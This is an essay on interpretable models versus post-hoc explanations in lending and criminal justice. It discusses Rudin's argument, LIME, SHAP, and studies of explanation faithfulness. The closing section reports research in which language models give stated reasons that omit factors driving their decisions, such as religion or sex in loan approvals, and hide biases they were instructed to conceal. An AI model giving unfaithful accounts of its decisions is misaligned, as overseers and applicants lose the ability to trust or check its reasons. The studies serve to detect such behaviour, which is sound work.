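A taxonomy is most useful for ruling methods out. A lender that has to give reasons for one refusal can rule out global methods, which describe only the whole model. If a vendor keeps the model secret, the lender can also rule out methods that need the model's weights. A global method is more useful to an auditor looking for discrimination across thousands of decisions. Speith notes that numbers may suit experts better than lay people, so a lender might give its developers a table of weights and its applicants a sentence explaining the decision.

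The methods that remain may still disagree. LIME and SHAP have the same entries in most columns of the table, but this doesn't guarantee that they will give an applicant the same reasons. Saliency methods mark the parts of an image that mattered to a model. A taxonomy would put them in a single category, but Rudin and colleagues say that researchers often get different results from different saliency methods.

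Speith proposes adding an axis for faithfulness. This would help, especially in separating methods that use a model's internals from those that only observe its outputs. But a method's faithfulness also depends on the model and the case. Guidotti and colleagues call it fidelity and measure it by how well a simple model reproduces the black box's outputs. Suppose the black box in the loan example refuses the 5% of applicants who have both marks against them and approves the rest. A simple model that approved everyone would agree with it 95% of the time, but would be wrong about every refused applicant, and these are the applicants who are owed an explanation.

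Guidotti and colleagues raise two questions but set them aside because the literature has too little on them: whether the person seeking an explanation can put new cases to the black box at will, and whether that person knows all the features it uses. A defendant challenging a secret risk score may have neither that access nor that knowledge. LIME would count as usable on any model, but it needs the model's outputs for altered inputs, and the defendant may have only one questionnaire and one score.

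## The argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

A defendant would not need LIME to understand a risk score if the court used a model that anyone could read. Written out in steps, Rudin's argument for such models is:

1. For most high-stakes decisions, there is an interpretable model as accurate as the best black box.
2. Post-hoc explanations of a black box are unfaithful to it or leave out too much.
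3. People can find mistakes in a readable model and its inputs, and can allow for facts the model lacks. A black box makes both much harder.
4. Companies that sell black boxes profit from opacity and do not pay for the errors, so they have little reason to change.

Conclusion: for high-stakes decisions, the law should stop organisations from using a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

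If premise 1 is true, switching to a readable model does not reduce accuracy. Premise 2 matters because, if it were false, a lender could keep its black box and explain it. Premise 3 describes the benefit of switching, and premise 4 is the reason to want a legal rule as well as better advice to developers.

Rudin supports premise 1 by observing that different kinds of model often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, such as credit and criminal records. For premise 2, Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. The conclusion also depends on the benefits of readable models outweighing their drawbacks, as these models may take longer to build or give away trade secrets.

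### Finding errors and adding facts

COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. According to Rudin, typing errors in them seem to be common and sometimes determine bail decisions. Suppose that each of 130 inputs has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a form contains no errors is then:

0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27

About 73% of forms contain at least one error, though Rudin says only that more than half would. For a model with three inputs, about 3% of forms would contain an error.

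The 1% error rate and the independence of errors are both assumptions. If a tenth of the clerks made all the mistakes, getting 10% of their entries wrong, the overall error rate would still be 1%, but only about 10% of forms would contain an error. An error also doesn't always change the decision. One wrong answer out of 130 may barely affect the score, whereas a wrong number of previous offences could easily change the output of a three-input model.

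The calculation is an argument for models with few features. A readable linear model with 130 features would have just as many faulty forms, while a neural network with three features would have few. Readability helps people find the errors and correct for them. For example, a scorecard that Rudin reproduces gives one point for two or more prior arrests and one point for being 18 to 24 at release. Someone released at 22 with two recorded prior arrests scores 2, which means a 73% risk of arrest within three years. If one of those arrests belongs to somebody else, a judge can subtract a point and see that the risk is 50%.

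An opaque model makes it harder for judges to allow for facts the model doesn't use. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who thinks the score already covers seriousness will leave it out altogether. A published list of inputs would prevent that mistake, even if the formula stayed secret. But even a readable scorecard doesn't show how many points seriousness deserves if it has no line for it.

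Developers benefit from readable models too. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, because it exposed problems in the dataset and false assumptions about it. But Rudin also describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which showed the type of equipment used. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Since imperfect explanations can catch some errors, the advantage in premise 3 is a matter of degree.

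### Who profits from opacity

Rudin's main example for premise 4 is again COMPAS. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was about as accurate as a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is free, and Rudin sees no clear way for a company to profit from it, while the owner of COMPAS can charge for a licence. The owner also loses nothing if a typing error in COMPAS keeps someone in prison too long, though the prisoner may suffer for years.

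In a second example, Google showed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while several other sources rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency already had a free index that, according to Rudin, would have given a reliable result.

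These cases show that companies can sell opaque models that are no better than free ones, but not that opacity made the companies careless. Rudin admits that outsiders will never find out why BreezoMeter's model failed, and a company whose ratings are visibly wrong may well lose customers.

The premise that a model's errors fall mainly on people who didn't choose it is most convincing for courts. The defendant serves the sentence, not the vendor or the officials who chose the product, but has no say in the purchase. A lender that builds its own model has more reason to want it to be accurate, because it loses money when borrowers default and misses out on profit when it refuses good customers. But a wrong refusal may cost the lender only the profit on one loan, while the applicant loses the chance to buy a home.

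Incentives may not be the main reason that black boxes are so common. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning don't try to create an interpretable model. Rudin also says that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods. Better training could make interpretable models more common even if opacity remained profitable.

### Two possible mandates

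Rudin proposes two legal rules. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. The second, weaker rule would allow black boxes but require any organisation introducing one to report how accurate interpretable methods were. The organisation would therefore have to try those methods, and others could judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the opacity.

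The ban applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it does not depend on premise 1 being true everywhere. If interpretable models were less accurate in some field, the ban would have no effect there.

The ban would be hard to apply, though. A developer who fails to find an accurate interpretable model hasn't proved that none exists. Rudin would put the burden of searching on the organisation that produces the black box, which gains if the search fails. The reporting rule has the same weakness. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, and a vendor would be tempted to do the same. An independent team could make the comparison instead if it had the vendor's data.

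"The same level of performance" is also ambiguous. Two models can have equal AUCs but make different numbers of mistakes at a lender's cut-off. If a regulator demanded exact equality, a vendor could escape the ban with a trivial advantage. If the regulator allowed a margin, some organisations would have to give up accuracy, which premise 1 could not justify. Vendors could also escape the ban by calling a lightly constrained model interpretable, since the term has no fixed definition.

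A ban on black-box models that have equally accurate interpretable alternatives works best against models that are secret but simple, as Rudin believes COMPAS is. The secret formula is itself such an alternative, so the vendor would have to publish it or stop selling the model.

Rudin acknowledges that the ban could discourage companies from doing useful work if governments applied it too broadly. The reporting rule seems the better place to start because it would produce much of the evidence a regulator needs to enforce a ban, and it would do little harm if premise 1 were wrong.

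### Trade secrets and building costs

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency, including that people lose privacy when datasets become public and that companies lose their competitive edge. Privacy is not much of a problem for a short scorecard, since a lender can publish the points without publishing its customers' records.

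A more serious objection is that companies may invest less in building good models if rivals can copy them for free. This is compatible with all four premises, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the benefits of switching outweigh the drawbacks. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects academics and charitable foundations to be interested in such work. This would suit courts, because governments already pay for the models and don't compete with each other. It would suit lenders less well, because a bank with a better model can offer good borrowers lower rates than its rivals, and it is not obvious who would pay the bank to give up that advantage.

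But if premise 1 is right, many of these secrets are valuable only to their owners. A court loses nothing when a company withdraws a secret product that performs no better than three freely available rules.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of work. Finding the most accurate model within strict limits on its form is usually computationally harder than fitting an unrestricted one. Experts in the field have to help set those limits, and many organisations employ nobody with the right training. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. Software has made this easier, and the program that produced the three-rule list took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

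This objection weakens premise 1 in practice, because an accurate readable model is of little use to a bank if nobody there can build it. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model. That may be true for society as a whole, but the lender pays the analysts, while applicants bear much of the cost of the flaws. The reply is also stronger for large lenders. If a readable model took an extra $200,000 of work, it would add $2 per application for a lender with 100,000 applications and $200 for a lender with 1,000.

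### Gaming a published model

A readable model might match a black box's accuracy on past records, then become less accurate once people know how it works and change their behaviour to get better scores. This gaming is an objection to premise 1, because equal accuracy on past records does not guarantee equal accuracy in use.

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a model only in a narrow range of situations. The model must rely on features loosely connected to what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change those features without too much expense or effort, and know enough about the model to change them in the right way. Their changes must also lead to a worse decision, since someone who has truly become a lower risk deserves the better score.

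One example is a model that predicts rearrest from prior arrests, employment, gang membership and behaviour in prison. A prisoner can't change the number of prior arrests but can behave well in prison. Prisons want to encourage good behaviour, though it may reveal little about what the prisoner will do after release. The three-rule list is even harder to game because it uses only age, sex and previous offences.

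Part of this analysis counts against Rudin. Cofone and Strandburg say that complexity makes a model difficult to game, because people would have to coordinate changes to many features at once. A short published model lacks this protection, so its builders have to choose features that are hard to fake. A lender could, for example, use the average card balance over a year instead of the balance on the day of the application.

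Theoretical work on gaming has found drawbacks to both publishing a model and hiding it. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, divide the designer's cost when the model is public by its cost when the model is hidden. They assume that people can respond strategically only to a public model. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, use examples such as credit scoring to study people who try to learn and game a hidden model too. They define the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between hidden and public models designed to withstand gaming, and they give a condition under which hiding the model increases the error. This can happen because a lender with a hidden model has to predict what applicants think the model is, as well as how they will respond.

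In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people cannot see the current model, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the model can multiply the worst-case limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets the weights. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that a firm benefits from publishing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions. These results show that secrecy is not automatically the safer choice, but they depend on simplified assumptions about behaviour, so a particular lender can't use them to predict how much gaming to expect.

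### Proven accuracy instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories, meanwhile, have harmed patients. Doctors long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

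London wants developers to prove a model's accuracy for a specific task, test it against current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it after release. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because a less accurate model may miss more disease.

London also challenges premise 3, using the pneumonia model described earlier. The model's predictions were right for patients receiving normal care. London thinks readable models may even encourage people to misuse such predictions, because people who can see a model's associations may mistake them for causes.

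Most of this doesn't count against Rudin's ban, which applies only when accuracy is equal. London's argument is stronger against a ban that accepts some loss of accuracy. Even then, accuracy is harder to prove in lending and the courts than in a clinical trial. Cofone and Strandburg point out that only released defendants have had the chance to be arrested again, so the records can't show whether a model was right about those who were detained. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refused. High average accuracy also doesn't help a defendant whose own form contains a typing error.

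In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that prioritising interpretability over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even to more accurate black boxes, and that a black box's extra accuracy helps nobody if doctors won't use it.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By this standard, a lender that refuses applications automatically needs an interpretable model more than a judge does who treats a score as one consideration among several. But the judge has to combine the score with other facts, and according to premise 3, a black box makes that difficult.

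### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that people expect more transparency from machines than humans can provide. Loan officers rely partly on first impressions, such as how well an applicant dresses, and, as Lipton also noted, the reasons they give may not be the real ones. Judges have similar limitations. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects them much as it affects jurors, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

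They think the standard of transparency should depend on the stakes, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes the decision. People usually justify a decision with a few practical reasons, and a machine could do the same by listing the factors that counted most or stating what would have changed the outcome. They criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which said that regulators must be able to require more transparent AI in some fields, even if it is less accurate. They would probably accept a double standard if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

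This is mainly an objection to premise 2. Even if post-hoc explanations are incomplete, they may be no worse than the reasons society accepts from judges and loan officers.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the double standard argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and that if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill rejects the second because human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person, while opaque AI systems vary widely and change quickly. People have long experience of human prejudice, but a model may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the claim that people and AI are equally opaque. People who give a reason for a decision often adjust their later behaviour to fit it, but an AI system's explanations don't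 affect its later behaviour in this way.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that practical reasons are sometimes not enough. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, a faulty sensor had led the Boeing 737 Max's automatic stability system to push the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would not reveal the design fault, its heavy reliance on a single sensor. They add that people can redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain, and so have more responsibility for what it does.

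The double-standard charge is a good objection to banning every model that people can't fully explain, especially if a less reliable human would make the decision instead. It is a much weaker objection to Rudin's ban, which depends on a comparison between models. If a court can choose between two equally accurate models, the opacity of judges' own reasoning is no reason to choose the one it can't understand. As Günther and Kasirzadeh point out, even Zerilli and colleagues accept that there is a reason to make decisions as transparent as possible when doing so has little downside.

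## Post-hoc explanations and their faithfulness

Rudin's second premise is that post-hoc explanations of a black box are unfaithful to it or leave out too much. This matters a great deal in lending. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that fitting whichever model predicts best and then explaining it with SHAP or LIME has become close to standard practice there. Both methods give each feature a number, and the loan example is small enough to check those numbers against everything the black box does.

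### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). It makes many altered copies of the case in question, runs the black box on each one, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

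Here *f*(*z*) is the black box's output for the altered copy *z*, π(*z*) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, so the user gets a short list of feature weights.

Suppose LIME tries all four combinations in the loan example equally often. If they all have the same weight, the best-fitting sum gives a risk of 0% for no marks, 15% for one and 30% for both, so each mark is worth 15 percentage points. The user can also make the weight fall with each changed feature. If the weight halves with each change, each mark is worth 18.3 points, and if it drops to a tenth, 23.2. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the figure approaches 25 points, which is how much the refused applicant's risk would fall without one of the marks. Because "near one case" has no fixed meaning, the user's choice of neighbourhood width can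 change the answer considerably.

LIME has to draw its copies at random when there are more features, so two runs can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook.

LIME can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's weights showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

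### SHAP

SHAP uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing what a team has earned among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. The method starts from a baseline, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. The change depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

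φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't include feature *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

With two features there are only two orders. In this calculation for the refused applicant, the baseline is the 5% risk of someone with neither mark:

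| Order | Late payment adds | High card balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 10 − 5 = 5 points | 35 − 10 = 25 points |
| High balance first | 35 − 10 = 25 points | 10 − 5 = 5 points |
| Average | 15 points | 15 points |

The baseline and the two contributions add up to the model's output (5 + 15 + 15 = 35). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property and two others. The second property is that a missing feature gets zero. The third is that a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

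The proof doesn't determine which baseline to use. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output, which would be 15% if the four kinds of applicant were equally common. A late payment alone then raises the expected risk to 22.5%, and adding the high balance raises it to 35%. These steps are 7.5 and 12.5 points, so each mark is worth 10 points on average. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the two marks now account for 20 points in total, a third less than before.

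Correlated features can also lead SHAP to credit a feature the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output for people who match the person being assessed on the features in *S*. Suppose a model uses late payments but ignores postcode, and everyone in one postcode has a late payment while nobody elsewhere does. Postcode then predicts the model's output as well as late payment does, so SHAP splits the credit equally between them. Software can avoid this by treating the features as independent, but then it has to run the model on combinations that may not exist, such as a person with a late payment in a postcode where nobody has one.

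An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, but takes the weights from the Shapley formula. In the loan example, those weights force the sum to equal 5% with no marks and 35% with both, so each mark again gets 15 points.

### How an applicant could misread the points

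An applicant who sees a risk of 35%, with 15 points for each mark, may subtract and conclude that paying off the card would leave a risk of 20%. That is still high enough for a refusal, so the applicant might not bother. But the black box would then return 10%, and the lender would approve the loan.

Nothing is wrong with the calculation. The 15 points are an average of 5 and 25, and only the 25 applies to someone who already has the other mark. The same subtraction gives different results for the other versions of LIME and SHAP:

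| Source of the points | Points for each mark | 35% minus those points | Apparent decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, from the average of 15% | 10 | 25% | Refuse |
| SHAP, from the 5% baseline | 15 | 20% | Refuse |
| LIME, equal weights | 15 | 20% | Refuse |
| LIME, weight halves per change | 18.3 | 16.7% | Approve |
| LIME, weight falls to a tenth per change | 23.2 | 11.8% | Approve |
| Running the black box without one mark | 25 | 10% | Approve |

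Each method gives a correct result for the question it was designed for, but only the last row answers the applicant's question. A counterfactual explanation would avoid the problem because it comes from running the altered case through the model.

### Would a faithful explanation replace the model?

Rudin puts premise 2 bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." A perfectly faithful explanation could replace the black box, so an explanation that accompanies a black box must be inaccurate for some inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they ask only that LIME be faithful near the case it explains.

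The dilemma holds for explanations meant to represent the whole model in readable form, but many explanations cover much less. For example, "With a low card balance, this applicant's risk would be 10%" is exactly true of the black box. Anyone with access to the model can confirm it by running the model once more, but nobody could use it to score a different applicant. A partial explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful without making the model redundant.

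An explanation can still leave out too much, which is the other half of Rudin's premise. Rudin gives the example of a classifier whose saliency map for a picture of a Siberian husky was essentially the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map showed which part of the picture the network used, but not how the network used it. Similarly, the statement about the card balance leaves out that removing the late payment would work just as well.

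Rudin also argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and so nobody can trust any of them. This conclusion is too strong for a lender, which can run both models on each applicant and discard the explanation whenever they disagree. The argument is more convincing for applicants, who can't run this check. Even for the lender, matching outputs don't show that the two models reached them for the same reasons.

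Rudin uses an example from criminal justice to show how an explanation model can give the right output for the wrong reason. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation model could predict a risk score accurately from race even if the score never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a faulty inference when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so race may have seemed to matter only because the linear model couldn't reproduce how COMPAS uses age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling explanation models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

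### Early tests of explanation methods

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model they are meant to explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't be explaining what the original network learned.

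Maps based on plain gradients and on GradCAM, which uses a network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should when parts of the network were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, but the signs of the values, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original.

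*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed on specially built tasks where the researchers knew which object in the image determined the label. The original failures still show that a convincing picture is poor evidence of faithfulness, but they don't prove that the method is always useless. A convincing list of reasons for refusing a loan is probably poor evidence too, although neither study tested one.

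For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, all of whom used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

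The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order, and in which direction each one pushed the output. They didn't expect the numbers to match. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. They tested six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and confirmed that the methods often disagreed. A lender that chooses the reason codes for a refusal notice from the top features could therefore give an applicant different reasons if it switched methods.

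In an online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The sample is small, but every participant's job is to understand these models.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being unfaithful. In the loan example, LIME gives 23.2 points and SHAP gives 15 because LIME describes a small neighbourhood, while SHAP averages over the orders in which features are added. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with a description of what the method measures.

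Critics also complain that small changes to an applicant's details can change the explanation even when the prediction stays the same. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) calls this instability an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. Some of it is avoidable, since more samples make LIME's weights steadier. If a model treats two similar applicants differently, faithful explanations of their scores should also differ.

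People can also manipulate explanations on purpose, for instance to make a biased model look fair.

### What a feature's points can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) uses proofs rather than experiments to study methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the points it gives to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if a feature's points for the sum of two models equal its points for the first model plus its points for the second.

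Suppose two models predict risk from income alone. Both give a certain applicant a risk of 35% and average 15% over all applicants, so SHAP attributes 20 percentage points to income in both cases. A slightly higher income would lower this applicant's risk in one model and raise it in the other, so we can't tell from the SHAP value which model the lender is using.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models with many features. If the class of models is flexible enough, then for any number of points and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the class has both. Someone who sees only the points therefore can't do better than random guessing on questions such as whether more income would help.

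The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that lenders use them. If a lender required that risk never rise with income, this would rule out one of the two models, and the direction of income's effect would be clear without an explanation. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who can run the model on new cases. The problem it describes is worst for applicants, who usually get the explanation without the model.

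*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. Attributing part of the risk to both marks together would similarly help the refused applicant. The risk of 35% divides into a 5% baseline, 5 points for each mark and another 20 points for having both. Removing one mark takes away its own 5 points and the shared 20, which correctly leaves 10%. But these four numbers also reproduce all four rows of the table, so the explanation has become a readable copy of the model, as Rudin's dilemma predicts. With hundreds of features, there would be too many possible groups for anyone to read.

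### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

A recent study is more favourable to black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They convert each explanation into one curve per feature, showing the effect of each of its values, and add up the curves. They fit only the overall level, so a good result has to come from the explanation.

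They tested four methods (SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects) on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones, with four kinds of black box. Accumulated local effects are similar to partial dependence plots but avoid unrealistic combinations of features. The table shows results for the real datasets. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the rebuilt predictor reproduces on new cases, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The AUCs are measured against the actual outcomes, not the black box's outputs.

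| Predictor | Fidelity as given | Fidelity after rescaling the curves | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | – | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | – | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
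| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, SHAP's fidelity fell from 0.798 to −0.416, so the explanations contain information about the models. LIME did much better after rescaling because its weights were informative but too small.

Selbæk and Hammer say that their results count somewhat against Rudin's argument. A lender that keeps the black box gets the highest accuracy, and the SHAP curves convey almost as much about the outcome as the additive model does. They also prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. Correlation between features makes the summary worse, but most of the models lost only about 1% to 2% of fidelity at a correlation of 0.3. At 0.85, the loss ranged from 4% to 59%.

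This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can describe most of what a model does, and it counts against a version of premise 2 that treats them all as worthless. It is weaker as a defence of black boxes in lending. The black box beat the additive model by 0.017 because it used interactions between features, which, as Selbæk and Hammer point out, no additive explanation can convey. The explanations therefore leave out the part of the model that might justify using it. In the loan example, an interaction pushed the applicant over the cut-off.

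High average fidelity doesn't prevent people from misreading a single case either. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the rebuilt loan model gives risks of 0%, 15%, 15% and 30%. Its fidelity is 0.82 and it gets all four decisions right, but an applicant who subtracts 15 points from the real score of 35% still reaches the wrong conclusion.

None of the 13 real datasets was about lending. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit dataset because more than 60% of its columns had only two values, and the test can't distinguish between these methods on such columns. They also say their results don't settle the debate, which depends partly on whether people can audit and challenge decisions.

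The same study tested six measures of explanation quality, including its own, by checking whether each rated an intact explanation better than a damaged one. Faithfulness correlation, an established measure, did so 98% of the time and the study's new measure 97%. A measure called infidelity rated the shuffled explanation better in about 65% of cases. Two measures that give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features usually rated the damaged version better. A lender could therefore report a good score for an explanation that is wrong.

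### Reasons given by language models

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that the reasons a language model gives for its own decisions are faithful, because the model generates both by the same process, without access to information about that process. Asking for reasons may also change the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the reasons are informative anyway. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and collected the answers and explanations. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a similar question, in which at most two facts about the person were different. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

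gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% has a gain of one third. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

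But for the models they checked, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models predicted the next answer wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

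In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affect language models' decisions but do not appear in the reasons the models give. They tested seven 2025 models on as many as 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in pairs that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. They checked whether the decisions differed systematically and whether the models cited that factor in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A factor counted as unstated if the models cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

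Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, but only 12.4% of its responses mentioned religion in cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications, its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points without mentioning this in their explanations. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English.

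The applications were artificial, and another language model wrote the variations, which may sometimes have changed more than the intended factor. In a check with planted biases, however, the method found 85% of those a model was instructed to hide and never flagged one that was stated openly in the model's output.

These two studies are compatible. An explanation can leave out a factor that changes about 4 decisions in 100 and still predict a model's behaviour well enough to do well on Mayne and colleagues' test. For a bank checking for discrimination, that factor may matter most. Stated reasons seem more reliable as a guide to a model's main criteria than as evidence that nothing else affected the decision.

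In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested whether individual stated reasons affected models' choices. Small open models chose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and named a fact missing from a profile they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence stating that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this moved the choice to the rejected profile more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with odds about 3.6 times as high. The result did not replicate in a second group of three models. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. A lender could check for this error by comparing a model's stated reasons with the application.

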